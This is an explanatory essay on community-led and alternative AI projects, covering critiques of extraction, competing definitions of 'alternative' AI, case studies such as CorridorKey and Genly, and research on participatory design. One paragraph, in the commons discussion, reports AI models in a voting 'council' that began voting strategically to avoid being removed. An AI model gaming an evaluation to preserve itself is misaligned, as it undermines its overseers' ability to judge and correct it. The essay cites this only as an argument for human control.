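# Community-led and alternative AI development: what counts as an alternative, and what small organisations have shown

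## What are these projects an alternative to?

Community-led and alternative AI organisations build tools outside the business models of large platform companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which build general AI models and sell or give access to them worldwide. The alternatives include a Māori radio broadcaster in New Zealand, African language start-ups, worker cooperatives and non-profit research institutes. Many build task-specific models, which do one defined job, such as transcribing a single language. Some are community-led, meaning that the people a tool is for, or whose data it uses, make decisions about it rather than only commenting on it. These organisations share the complaint that the mainstream industry is extractive, meaning that it takes data, labour or natural resources from people who have little say in the matter and little share in the gains. Whether the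 complaint is fair depends a good deal on how large models are made.

### Four inputs

A general AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes how such models are developed. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images or sound. In pre-training, they feed this data through a neural network, a mesh of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are called the model's weights. Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed broad information but which developers have not yet adapted to a particular purpose. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller,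 more carefully chosen dataset, build it into a product and release it. The process uses data, human labour, computing and capital, and critics object to something at each stage.

The data come largely from the public web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) estimates the scale at trillions of words from billions of pages. Much of this comes through Common Crawl, which the Mozilla Foundation describes as a California non-profit with only a handful of employees. It has copied billions of pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. The New York Times said in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training data for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The figure appears in Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*.

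Few of the people who wrote those pages agreed to this use, and they have only crude ways to refuse it. A site owner can post a file, robots.txt, that tells automated crawlers where they may not go, but it has no legal force. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training collections and used archived copies to trace their rules back to 2016. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) in the collections came from sites that fully barred at least one of the crawlers studied. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether a site without such a file had consented. Their figures therefore show how fast owners began to object once they knew what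 the crawlers were for, but not how many would have objected earlier.

The dispute has since moved to lawyers. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' work and delete what it already held (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Common Crawl's director denies that its crawler gets around paywalls and that it has misled publishers about removals. Common Crawl is a tiny non-profit with a public archive, not a platform company, and Longpre and colleagues warn that closing the web to crawlers will hurt academic and non-commercial AI as well as commercial AI.

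Labour is harder to see. Data workers are paid to record, transcribe, label or moderate the material that developers use to train or check AI systems. Fine-tuning relies heavily on them. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers and the training process rewards the kind they prefer. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) reports that developers often hand this work to crowds through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and that many of the workers earn little or nothing while a small group of researchers writes the categories and instructions. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that technology companies in the North typically outsource the work to precarious workers in poorer countries. Critics object both to the pay and to the division between those who decide what a label means and those who apply it. Developers may need slightly less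 of this labour now that they generate some of their fine-tuning data with other models.

Computing is the input with the clearest numbers. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) for weeks or months. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) collects Meta's disclosures about two of its models, which together took 7.38 million GPU-hours to pre-train on roughly 62 trillion tokens. A single chip would have needed more than 800 years. Meta put the emissions at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the local grid's electricity mix, and at zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy. Critics also count the water used, the land for data centres and the mining of minerals for chips.

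Some models are trained with much less computing. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports training an open model of the same name in about 250,000 GPU-hours, about a thirtieth of the hours used for Llama 4, though mostly on an older chip. It estimates the cost at €500,000, assuming €2 per hour and counting only computing.

Only organisations with enough capital can build a leading general AI system from scratch. The data, staff and computing now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Is Another AI Possible?*, Anis Rahman's critical study of the industry's economics, reproduces Stanford University estimates of the cost of single training runs: about $670 for the first transformer, the 2017 design on which most current models are based, $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. Rahman also reports that industry now produces 90.2% of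 notable models, and that private companies invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, against $5.3 billion of public spending. The objection here is more about power than extraction, because a few firms choose which problems AI will address and the universities that once led the field cannot keep up.

### Building on someone else's model

Few small organisations attempt all of this. They can start instead from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to download and run, whether or not the training data are public. Fine-tuning such a model takes a small fraction of the effort of pre-training. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model's output, a technique known as distillation. A group that wants a speech recogniser for its own language can fine-tune a large company's multilingual model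 on a few dozen or a few hundred hours of its own recordings.

The base models that companies publish greatly help small builders but also complicate their position. A project that fine-tunes one may have fair terms for its own recordings and still rely on data that the company gathered without asking anyone. It also depends on the company's willingness to publish the next model. But the company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the project can keep using the version it has.

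General models perform worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech available for training. Such a language can still have many speakers, as Hausa does with tens of millions. Common Crawl has acknowledged that English takes up too much of its web archive, and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to submit web addresses. This imbalance affects how well the models perform. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general systems as of late 2025 could not perform equally well in languages with much less digital presence than English.

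For speech tools, the usual yardstick is the word error rate (WER). It adds up the words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divides by the number of words actually spoken. If a speaker says 50 words and the transcript has 4 wrong, 2 missing and 1 added, then:

WER = (4 + 2 + 1) ÷ 50 = 14%

A lower word error rate is better. The rate can exceed 100%, because a system can insert any number of words that nobody said. It treats all errors alike, so a dropped "the" counts as much as a wrong surname. Two systems' rates are comparable only if both transcribed the same recordings, since 14% is much harder to achieve on a crackling archive tape than on clean studio speech.

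### The charge of extraction

The vocabulary of extraction comes from scholars of colonialism and the media. Its best-known version is from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who set it out in a journal article, *Data colonialism* (2018), and then in a book, *Data Grab*. In a 2024 interview with Anna D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books, they describe data colonialism as a social order, still taking shape, in which elites enrich themselves by a fresh seizure of what the world has. Older colonialism took land, resources and labour. They argue that the new form takes people's daily lives as data, and that it adds to the older injustices without replacing them.

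Colonisers described land as empty and nature as cheap, there for whoever had the means to work it. Couldry and Mejias argue that companies describe data in the same way, as abundant, without a real owner, and worthless until someone with advanced technology refines it. Everyone else is left to produce data and hand it over. In their view, because people produce data even while they chat with friends or watch videos, exploitation is no longer limited to the workplace, as it was in the classic Marxist account. They doubt that people can simply refuse, because they think the consent on which European data protection law relies is often a product of market pressure.

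They do not claim that the comparison with historical colonialism is exact, and they grant that "we personally may even benefit from the system". But the people harmed may not be the people who benefit. A comfortable user in London gives up data and receives a clean video feed, while a moderator in the Philippines watches the violent footage that the user never sees.

MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), the journalist Karen Hao's introduction to a series of reports, brought the idea to a wider public. Hao, too, says that calling the industry's conduct a repeat of colonial violence would diminish what past victims suffered. She draws a narrower parallel, arguing that the desire for profit pushes companies to reach more users and harvest more data, while an unspoken idea that people in poorer countries need less pay or stability makes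 their labour cheap. Her cases include data-labelling firms that found desperate workers in Venezuela during its economic collapse, and surveillance in South Africa. In a later interview with the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, before the 2026 India AI summit, Hao added minerals and sites for data centres to the list. She also criticised the habit of calling poor countries "data rich", which in her view invites them to give up the little they can offer in exchange for a say.

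Advocates usually pay too little attention to one difference between taking land and copying data. A settler who takes a field deprives the farmer of it, whereas a crawler that copies a web page leaves the page where it was. The best argument that copying still takes something comes from people with a market to lose. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group, says in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* that free copies harm its members' ability to license the same articles to AI developers. A copy can thus damage the value of the original without altering it. Communities that want to build and sell their own language tools have a similar worry, which the leaders of Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, describe as having their data taken and then sold back to them as a service.

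The companies have a strong reply, which is that their tools are cheap or free and that people choose them in vast numbers. Almost a billion people were using general AI systems for work and learning by early 2026. Some studies found that software developers with AI assistants finish certain tasks 20–30% faster. A general model can also draft a letter, explain a medical leaflet and correct a program, while a task-specific model can't do all three. Open-weight releases give people the model itself, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they have significant benefits, particularly for those with fewer resources. Some of the people who benefit speak the languages and live in the countries that the critics have in mind.

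The charge that AI development is "extractive" combines two claims, that people get little back and that they had no part in the decision. Pointing to free tools weakens only the first. A person may receive a useful chatbot and still have had no say in whether a company should train on her grandmother's recorded stories. Even on the first claim, the reply is weaker for low-resource languages, where the tools work less well. The critics, however, argue mostly from cases and historical analogy. Neither Hao's essay nor the interview with Couldry and Mejias measures what any community gave against what it received, so the size of the imbalance remains a matter of judgement.

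The label "data colonialism" does not automatically apply to large firms either. *Data colonialism and Indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews language projects in several regions. It applies the framework to government-led schemes and collaborations with large companies, and finds both serious ethical pitfalls and commendable practices.

### Where the alternatives came from

People wanted smaller-scale technology long before AI. The economist E. F. Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) argued for tools cheap enough for poor communities to own and simple enough for them to maintain, and a movement for "appropriate technology" grew around his argument. In the 2010s, activists and scholars applied a related idea to the internet with platform cooperatives, which are apps and websites owned by the people who work through them or use them rather than by outside investors. Rahman includes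 worker-owned platforms among the models for a different AI, along with data cooperatives, whose members jointly control their data and share the benefits.

Researchers in Africa began to organise for themselves. The Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of the continent's machine learning community, first met in 2017, and Masakhane, a volunteer network for research on African languages, followed in 2019. Hao writes that they asked how to design AI "by Africans for Africans", with tools that help preserve languages that English would otherwise crowd out.

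Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, joined Google in 2018 and co-led its team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 she co-wrote a paper on large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), the paper warned about their financial cost, their environmental impact and their tendency to promote racism. Gebru refused a demand to remove her name from it, and in December 2020 she lost her job. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. TIME reports both versions, though much of the press has adopted hers.

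A year later, on 2 December 2021, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a non-profit. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its backers, described it as a place where researchers could set their own agenda and work from within their own communities. Foundations funded the institute, and in *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gebru said that most of the grants were unrestricted, though she did not know how long that would last. "Distributed" refers to the staff, who lived in 14 countries by the end of 2023. The institute encourages them to stay where they are. Raesetje Sefala, for instance, worked from Johannesburg, using images of South African neighbourhoods to study how apartheid's geography has changed.

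DAIR also took a position on how to build AI. Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), an account of a lecture, quotes her as "totally against" the push for generality in machine learning and in favour of working "context by context, community by community". In a post for DAIR's second anniversary, she described the goal as many organisations around the world, each with small task-specific models, and with the profits from a language's technology going mainly to its speakers. Her example was Lesan, a machine translation start-up whose founder kept going after advisers said the big companies' models had made it obsolete. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), she said DAIR had tried to adopt some of the practices of Te Hiku Media, which built its own small computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon.

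## What counts as an alternative?

In *Alternative Tech Futures*, DAIR briefly defines its alternative as building small, decentralised models "tailored to specific needs" and imagining a future in which technology serves the most marginalised people. Other advocates start with different criteria, such as who owns a tool or whether the state pays for it. Several of them praise the same project, Te Hiku Media, so it is easy to miss how much they disagree.

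### The main definitions

DAIR's position is part practical and part speculative. The practical part is the goal Gebru set out on the institute's second anniversary. DAIR's *Many models for many people* presents this goal as a way to counter "one giant model for everything".

The speculative half is mostly writing. DAIR's *Possible Futures* series consists of stories and essays about a better near future. In one, content moderators start the day with a mindfulness session in a sunlit room, and every desk has a red button that brings help when the material gets too distressing. In another, a mother from Eritrea, where many families are still searching for missing relatives, mails a cheek swab and within weeks learns of a match for her daughter. DAIR also runs workshops. At one in April 2025, it asked participants to describe their imagined "techno-futures" and collected what they made in DAIR's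 *Possible Futures*, a zine (a small self-published magazine).

None of these pieces is a plan. Nobody in the moderators' story works out who pays for the sunlit room, and the moderators still have to look at the distressing material. The pieces may change what people think to ask for, though that is hard to measure.

The American technologist and blogger Anil Dash wrote something closer to a checklist. Dash (2025), in *What Would “Good” AI Look Like?*, gave six traits of a system that could credibly compete with today's products:

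- Content consent: creators have agreed to the use of their work, and share in any revenue if those are the terms.
- Freedom from hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent false statements: the system uses a method that avoids the problem, or clearly labels doubtful output.
- Green: the maker is clear about the energy that training and use consume, and steers people to ordinary search where that is enough.
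- Actually open source: the system meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires more than published weights.
- Community-led: a workers' cooperative, an open source collective, a university or a charity looks after it.
- Accessible: people can use it across devices, countries and abilities, and for longer than the venture capital lasts.

Dash calls the list partly a thought exercise and says it is incomplete. He also uses "community-led" loosely, so a tool run by a university could qualify even if its users had no vote.

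In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito describe AI as a stack of interdependent layers: hardware, cloud computing, models, labour and applications. A few companies control what they call the "extraction stack". In its place they propose a "solidarity stack", which workers, communities, cooperatives and public institutions would own layer by layer. Their precedent is American rural electrification. From the 1930s, farmers and small towns formed cooperatives to build their own power lines, and these cooperatives still supply about 42 million people.

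Scholz and Esposito's example for the data layer is MIDATA, a Swiss health platform whose patient members decide whether to share their records with researchers. Their example for labour is the Gamayyar African Tech Workers Cooperative in Kenya, where moderators, labellers and engineers are exploring whether they can develop and own local models. Scholz and Esposito say that 1.2 million workers in 53 countries are already building the solidarity stack, but that number covers the cooperative digital economy in general. They describe several of their examples as experimental, exploratory or modest in scale.

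In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) argue that AI should become a commons, a resource that its users maintain and govern together. Wikipedia is one of their models. They want AI to be founded on open source, public funding, democratic control and social ownership. They fear a repeat of what happened with Linux, the free operating system. Volunteers built it hoping to level the playing field, but it went on to power the largest technology companies, while many contributors earned nothing directly.

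Their evidence that communities can manage without vast computing power is weaker. They cite the YouTuber PewDiePie, who set up a "council" of AI models that answered questions and voted for the best answer. He told the models that he would remove any that kept failing to win votes, and they began voting strategically to avoid removal. He could see the problem and fix it by swapping in simpler models, because he controlled the whole system. The example is a good argument for control, but it shows little about how much computing power communities need, since he was running models that others had already trained.

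The last group wants public AI, provided by governments or non-profit bodies in the way they provide libraries or roads. In Public Knowledge's *Public AI White Paper* (2024), the Public AI Network defined it by public access, public accountability and permanent public goods. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, turned the idea into a six-level scale. This "gradient of publicness" rates projects by how accessible they are, what they are for and who controls them.

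| Level | What the provider offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company gives away components | PyTorch, a software library from Meta for building models |
| 2 | A company runs a platform that also serves public ends | Hugging Face Hub, where developers share models |
| 3 | Governments fund computing centres | The European Union's AI Factories |
| 4 | Public or non-profit bodies provide datasets and tools | Common Voice, Mozilla's speech collection |
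| 5 | A fully open system, but on commercial computing | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |
| 6 | Public data, public models and public computing | Alia, from Spain |

In a more recent brief, *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) call for universal access, public goals and public control. They consider a fully sovereign European stack neither achievable nor desirable, and by sovereignty they mean the ability to keep critical services going under stress.

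### Where the definitions conflict

The sharpest conflict is between open release and community control. Te Hiku Media turned down an American company that wanted to license its Māori recordings, saying that everything it did had to serve the Māori people first. Gebru told this story approvingly to the AI Now Institute. Kostakis and Tympas also admire Te Hiku, and mention the licence it wrote to stop anyone using its data against the community. But Tarkowski and Sieker define public AI by "universal, equal and non-discriminatory access", which a licence that puts one people first deliberately does not provide.

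Advocates of openness want outsiders to be able to inspect a system and build on it. A community that has already lost land, or nearly lost its language, has less reason to trust the outsiders with the most computing power. An open licence gives Google the same rights as a village school, and Google can do more with the data. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) similarly argues that publishing models doesn't by itself make them usable by everyone, because only a few actors have the resources to run, adapt and oversee them. It proposes public infrastructure, which would help the school run a model but wouldn't help a community that never wanted to publish its recordings.

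People disagree about what "open" means. *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* (Gimpel and Mirón Torres, 2026) describes a debate that was still going on in June 2026, involving the Open Source Initiative's definition, a separate standard for digital public goods (DPGs) and a new G7 account of levels of openness.

People also disagree over whether an alternative should change who owns AI or what it is for. In the same AI Now Institute interview, Gebru rejected the idea of doing "ChatGPT, but with fewer resources" and asked why anyone needed chatbots. She was torn when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaper model, because she thought it showed that constraint produces innovation, but it was still a large language model.

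Gebru's objection is as much about engineering as politics. A speech recogniser has a constrained input and a defined output, so people can tell when it is wrong. A chatbot accepts anything and may produce anything, and she argues that nobody can make such a system safe. She compares it to designing one vehicle to carry either one person or a hundred, by land, sea or air. Her example of the damage is Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, which doctors have used for patient notes and which sometimes invents whole sentences. In one case it turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into an account of a killing with a "terror knife". The example only partly fits her argument, because Whisper does nothing but transcribe and translate speech, which makes it far closer to a task-specific model than ChatGPT is.

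Public AI advocates such as the Public AI Network hold instead that some AI capabilities are so important for taking part in public life that everyone should have them. If they are right, a general assistant is like electricity, and the main dispute should be over who owns it. If Gebru is right, making a chatbot public does not remove its faults. Scholz and Esposito draw on both views, praising small local models and also recommending Apertus, a large language model that two Swiss federal universities trained on public computers.

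The same people disagree about scale. Sieker and colleagues want at least one fully open model close to the best proprietary systems, which only a state or an alliance of states is likely to pay for. Dash (2026), in *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*, wants many small tools from small, responsible makers rather than a "ChatGPT killer". Gebru has seen the problems small makers face. Lesan and other language companies heard that a big model had made them obsolete, and customers told such companies to come back when they covered more languages. She proposes a federation in which the small organisations share data with each other and offer customers a single connection to all their languages.

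A federation and a big public model could coexist, though they would probably compete for the same grants. Sieker and colleagues ask for specialised smaller models as well as a big public one. "Public" also means something different to a minority that distrusts its government. Kostakis and Tympas recognise this, and present data cooperatives as an alternative to state surveillance as well as to companies.

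### Six questions

Most of what these writers ask for comes down to six questions, which anyone can put to a project separately:

- Purpose: what job does the tool do, who wanted it, and would something simpler do?
- Ownership: who can change, sell or close it, and what would stop them?
- Data: did the people whose words, voices or pictures went into it agree, including those behind the base model?
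- Labour: who recorded, labelled and checked the material, for what pay and with what say?
- Infrastructure: whose computers train and run it, and could the project move to others?
- Funding: who pays, and what do they expect in return?

Labour is the criterion that definitions of alternative AI most often leave out. It is not among Dash's six traits, Kostakis and Tympas's four foundations or the three pillars of European public AI. Scholz and Esposito give it its own layer, and DAIR works on it directly.

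The ownership question needs its second half because of an objection that the Canadian education technologist Stephen Downes (2025) raised to Dash's list. He pointed out that universities and research groups had looked after AI before, and that it went corporate as soon as there was money in it. The same stewards could let that happen again. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, is an obvious example of the shift. An alternative therefore needs both a good owner today and a rule that binds the next owner, such as a cooperative's statutes or a licence that outlives its author.

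Two of Dash's traits do not fit neatly into the six questions. Freedom from hallucination does not distinguish an alternative, because accuracy matters in any tool. Openness bears on all six questions, since outsiders can seldom check the answers to them without it, but a company can publish everything about a model and still have bad answers to those questions.

### Three hard cases

CorridorKey is a small program that removes green screens from film footage. Niko Pueringer, a co-founder of the video studio Corridor Digital, built it although he is not a software developer. In *(One) Good AI Is Here*, Dash (2026) presented it as perhaps the first good AI.

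When a camera films an actor in front of a green screen, the pixels at the edge of the hair mix the hair's colour with the green behind it. Older tools cut those pixels out crudely, and artists spend hours repairing the result. Pueringer wanted CorridorKey, a neural network, to work out the subject's true colour and transparency at each pixel. Training it required examples with known answers, which real footage can't supply. Digital Production's *Beeble adds CorridorKey green screen model* (2026) explains that the studio rendered computer-generated scenes against green, then rendered the same subject without the background and with exact transparency values. Software varied the lighting, materials and movement to produce many such pairs.

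CorridorKey meets the criterion of purpose very well, because an artist built it for a job that artists had. It does nearly as well on infrastructure, since it runs on the user's own machine and sends nothing back. According to the project's introductory notes, the first version needed about 23 gigabytes of graphics memory, and therefore an expensive card, but Dash reports that volunteers soon got it running on ordinary desktop computers. The studio earns its income from videos and fan subscriptions, so the tool does not have to make money.

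Dash wrote that the training data were entirely consensual. That is true of the green-screen scenes, but the network was built on a model already trained on other images. CorridorKey's *LLM Handover Guide*, a technical note for AI coding assistants, identifies the network's core as a version of Hiera, an image model. CorridorKey's *The Neural Network*, the documentation of a community version, adds that Meta developed Hiera and pretrained it on ImageNet. The model's file name contains the same information in code, which Hugging Face's *Model card for hiera_base_224.mae_in1k_ft_in1k* explains for a smaller sister model. Researchers gathered ImageNet's photographs from the web without asking the photographers, and paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them. The photographers probably lose nothing from a better green-screen tool, but the word "entirely" is wrong, and the answer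 on labour should include the crowd workers.

CorridorKey's development drew more on the mainstream industry. Pueringer wrote the training software with a commercial AI tool, and in his notes he advises beginners to install CorridorKey with a free one from Google.

CorridorKey's licence raises the dispute over openness again. Anyone may use the tool, even on paid film work, but repackaging and selling it or offering it as a paid online service requires the studio's agreement. Open source licences in the usual sense allow both without permission. Dash called this "a distinction without a difference", although a year earlier he had insisted on the Open Source Initiative's strict definition. The restriction is arguably what keeps CorridorKey from repeating Linux's history, because a company can't just take the tool and charge for access. The cloud service Beeble already offers it in plans that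 start at $19 a month, which the licence permits only with the studio's agreement. Volunteers can improve the code or publish their own version under the same terms, but this gives them no say in the licence.

The second case is a hypothetical cooperative of twenty translators who pay a large platform company for access to its model. They own their business equally, vote on what to use the model for and share what they earn, so it is hard to do better on ownership and purpose. But their clients' documents go to the company's servers, and the translators have no influence over whose text trained the model or what the people who rated its outputs earned. The company could also raise the price or withdraw the model next month.

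Scholz and Esposito insist that a democratic AI "cannot simply rent space on the extraction stack." This is more useful as an instruction to take back one layer at a time than as a literal rule. Taken literally, it would rule out most small cooperatives, which cannot buy a data centre. It would also be hard on Scholz and Esposito's own examples. MIDATA is a model of how to govern data, but we can't infer from that who made its chips. The translators could gain some control over infrastructure by moving to an open-weight model on a rented server, without waiting until they can fix the rest.

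The third case, an open-weight model trained on scraped text, is nearly the opposite of the cooperative. A company chose the purpose, or left it open, and paid for the training with its own money. It collected the text without asking and may disclose little about its data workers. But anyone with a suitable computer can run the model privately and keep it, which may matter more than everything else on the list to a clinic that must keep patient notes on the premises.

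A fully open model such as OLMo goes further because its makers also publish the training text. Writers can check whether their work is in it, but they had no chance to refuse its use.

Requiring a good answer to all six questions would exclude these three and almost every project that fine-tunes a large company's base model. Requiring only one good answer would include Meta, because of PyTorch. No threshold in between is obviously right, because people weigh the questions differently. A photographer may care most about consent, and a moderator in Nairobi about pay and counselling. Good answers also don't cancel bad ones, since fair wages for the engineers don't compensate a family whose recordings someone took.

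Giving up the label lets a company advertise its best answer and keep quiet about the others. Scholz and Esposito already warn of "co-op-washing". A project that publishes all six answers, including the bad ones, is harder to mistake for something it isn't. A community can still treat one question as a veto, as Te Hiku did with its recordings.

### Two attempts to apply criteria

In 2026 the British magazine Ethical Consumer, which has rated companies since 1989, began rating chatbots. *Ethical AI Companies* scores 12 AI tools out of 100 in separate categories, including privacy, climate and military work. The privacy score depends on whether a provider trains on users' chats, stores them or can read them, and whether the tool runs on open source software. Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, and Thaura, founded by two Syrian brothers, got full marks for privacy. Le Chat, from the French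 company Mistral, came third with 40. Most companies scored zero out of 100 on military links, and the highest climate score was 20.

Separate scores let readers see that the most private chatbot may still have a poor climate record, and the magazine calls ethical AI "more a spectrum" than a fixed category. It also tells readers to ask first whether they need AI at all, which is the question about purpose, although a guide that compares chatbots can't do much to answer it. The privacy rating covers what happens to users' conversations but not where the training text came from. Some marks rely on companies' own statements. Thaura, for example, got full marks in the category on Israel and Palestine after stating that it would not work with entities in Israel. Readers who do not share the magazine's politics can ignore that category because it is scored separately.

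The Media Economies Design Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder tried out its criteria by building Genly, a research assistant that answers questions about the lab's collections, such as a database of historical communities that governed themselves and a set of oral history interviews. Genly gives short answers with links to the sources. *Beyond Binary Ethics in AI Discourse*, a developer's account of the project, describes a matrix the team drew up before starting. One side lists the layers of an AI system: training, models, inference (running the model), agents and interfaces. The other lists five areas of concern: social, technological, governance, economic and environmental.

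The team then had to compromise in nearly every layer. It hosted the interface itself and first tried running small models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, on its own server, but they were not capable enough. It moved to GreenPT, a cloud service that runs on renewable energy and has stronger privacy terms than most. However, GreenPT's model derives from GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The developer concedes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-OSS using dirty energy and text taken without permission. Much of the code for Genly came from Claude, Anthropic's commercial model.

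The lab had also not yet asked for consent from people whose work is in the collections, some of whom are uncomfortable with AI of any kind. The developer thinks the lab must do so before Genly goes public. If someone objects, the team can delete their work without retraining anything, because Genly looks up passages in a store of documents when a user asks a question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

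After this, the developer opposed both refusing AI outright and embracing it, and favoured righting specific wrongs layer by layer. The developer argues that refusal is easy for people who were not using the technology anyway and does not stop those who build it badly. This is unfair to some refusers. Students and staff at the same university were protesting against a multimillion-dollar contract with OpenAI, and refusing a contract has a direct effect.

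The most useful finding is that Genly does two jobs on the same model and server, and one seems more doubtful than the other. In the first, it interviews people about the rules and protocols they live by and turns their answers into structured records. The developer likes this use because answering questions makes people reflect. Its use as a research assistant seems more doubtful because it puts a machine between researchers and the sources they ought to be reading, and because it begins to invent things when asked to compare several collections at once.

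## What makes a project community-led, and who speaks for the community?

The people whose work is in Genly's collections may be able to have it removed, but they had no part in deciding whether to build a research assistant. Projects that call themselves "community-led" or "participatory" differ a great deal in how much say they give people in that kind of decision.

### Degrees of involvement

Suppose a university team wants to build a speech recogniser for a language with a few thousand speakers. At the least, the speakers are a data source. The team trains on old radio broadcasts, and the people on the tapes may never hear of it. If the team holds a meeting to ask what the tool should do, it is consulting the speakers, but it can ignore their answers. In co-design, speakers and engineers decide together what to record, which spelling to use and which mistakes matter most, though the university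 still controls the money and the timetable. A veto lets the speakers withhold recordings, as Te Hiku Media did when it turned down the American company, or block a release, but it doesn't let them start a project. Speakers who own the project can start work as well as stop it, because they hold the recordings and the model and hire the engineers.

A group need not reach these levels in order. It can have a veto over its recordings but no say in the design, or spend months co-designing a tool that someone else then sells.

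Most rankings of community participation derive from a 1969 article on city planning by Sherry Arnstein, who described a ladder of eight rungs from manipulation to citizen control. She classed the middle rungs (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism. *The Right to AI* (2025) ranks ordinary AI practice as informing or consultation at best.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, extend the idea of participation to people who take part without knowing it. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes the photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet and anyone who has picked out images in a reCAPTCHA test. Justice means long partnerships that benefit both sides, which they doubt a company can offer. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language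 of partnership for what is only work or consultation. They argue from examples and do not measure how often this happens.

### How often participants decide anything

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) set out four modes of participation, in which a project consults people, includes them, collaborates with them or lets them own the process. They used this scale to classify 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved.

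| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Meet the researchers more than once | 18 |
| Help set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, its features or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Decide against using AI | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues searched. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would have missed any project in which the community persuaded the researchers not to build one. The search method doesn't explain the eights. Project leads also chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects.

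The interviewed researchers mostly wanted to do better, and blamed short grants, publication deadlines and management targets. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought that was better than nothing. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 practitioners, interviewed ten and found that companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons.

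Delgado and colleagues don't treat ownership as the right goal for every project. Running a system takes time, and people with jobs and children may reasonably prefer good consultation to ownership.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection, looks far more encouraging. It maps 131 participatory AI projects and classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and only six as public consultation. But it includes only projects where public documents show some way for outsiders to influence decisions, so it cannot show how common such influence is. It also leans towards places that publish in English, with 71 of the projects in the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya. As in the earlier count, participants helped define the problem (85 projects) and took part in governance (72) far more often than they helped train the model (16) or develop it (nine).

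Large general models raise a further difficulty, because their developers ask for outside input but decide themselves what to do with it. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods they use. Crowd workers rate answers during fine-tuning, and in red teaming, invited experts try to make a model misbehave. In one exercise by Anthropic, about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained a model on those that drew wide agreement.

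Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. Companies answer to shareholders and gain little by sharing control, and people have nothing concrete to decide about a model meant for every purpose. A teacher can say a good deal about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether respect matters more than clarity in a general-purpose chatbot. A change of owner would remove only the first cause, which is a problem for proposals that governments provide a general model.

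Suresh and colleagues propose putting the decisions in a layer between the base model and the finished tool. Patient groups, for instance, could pool recordings of their members' accents and tune a shared medical transcription model, and each clinic and its patients could then decide whether to use it. The proposal gives small organisations a real role, but its three example cases are hypothetical.

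### Masakhane

Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, tried to open up the stages that these studies found mostly closed. It began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, when African institutions had little presence in language technology. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) report in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* that five of the 2,695 affiliations at the field's main conferences in 2018 were African.

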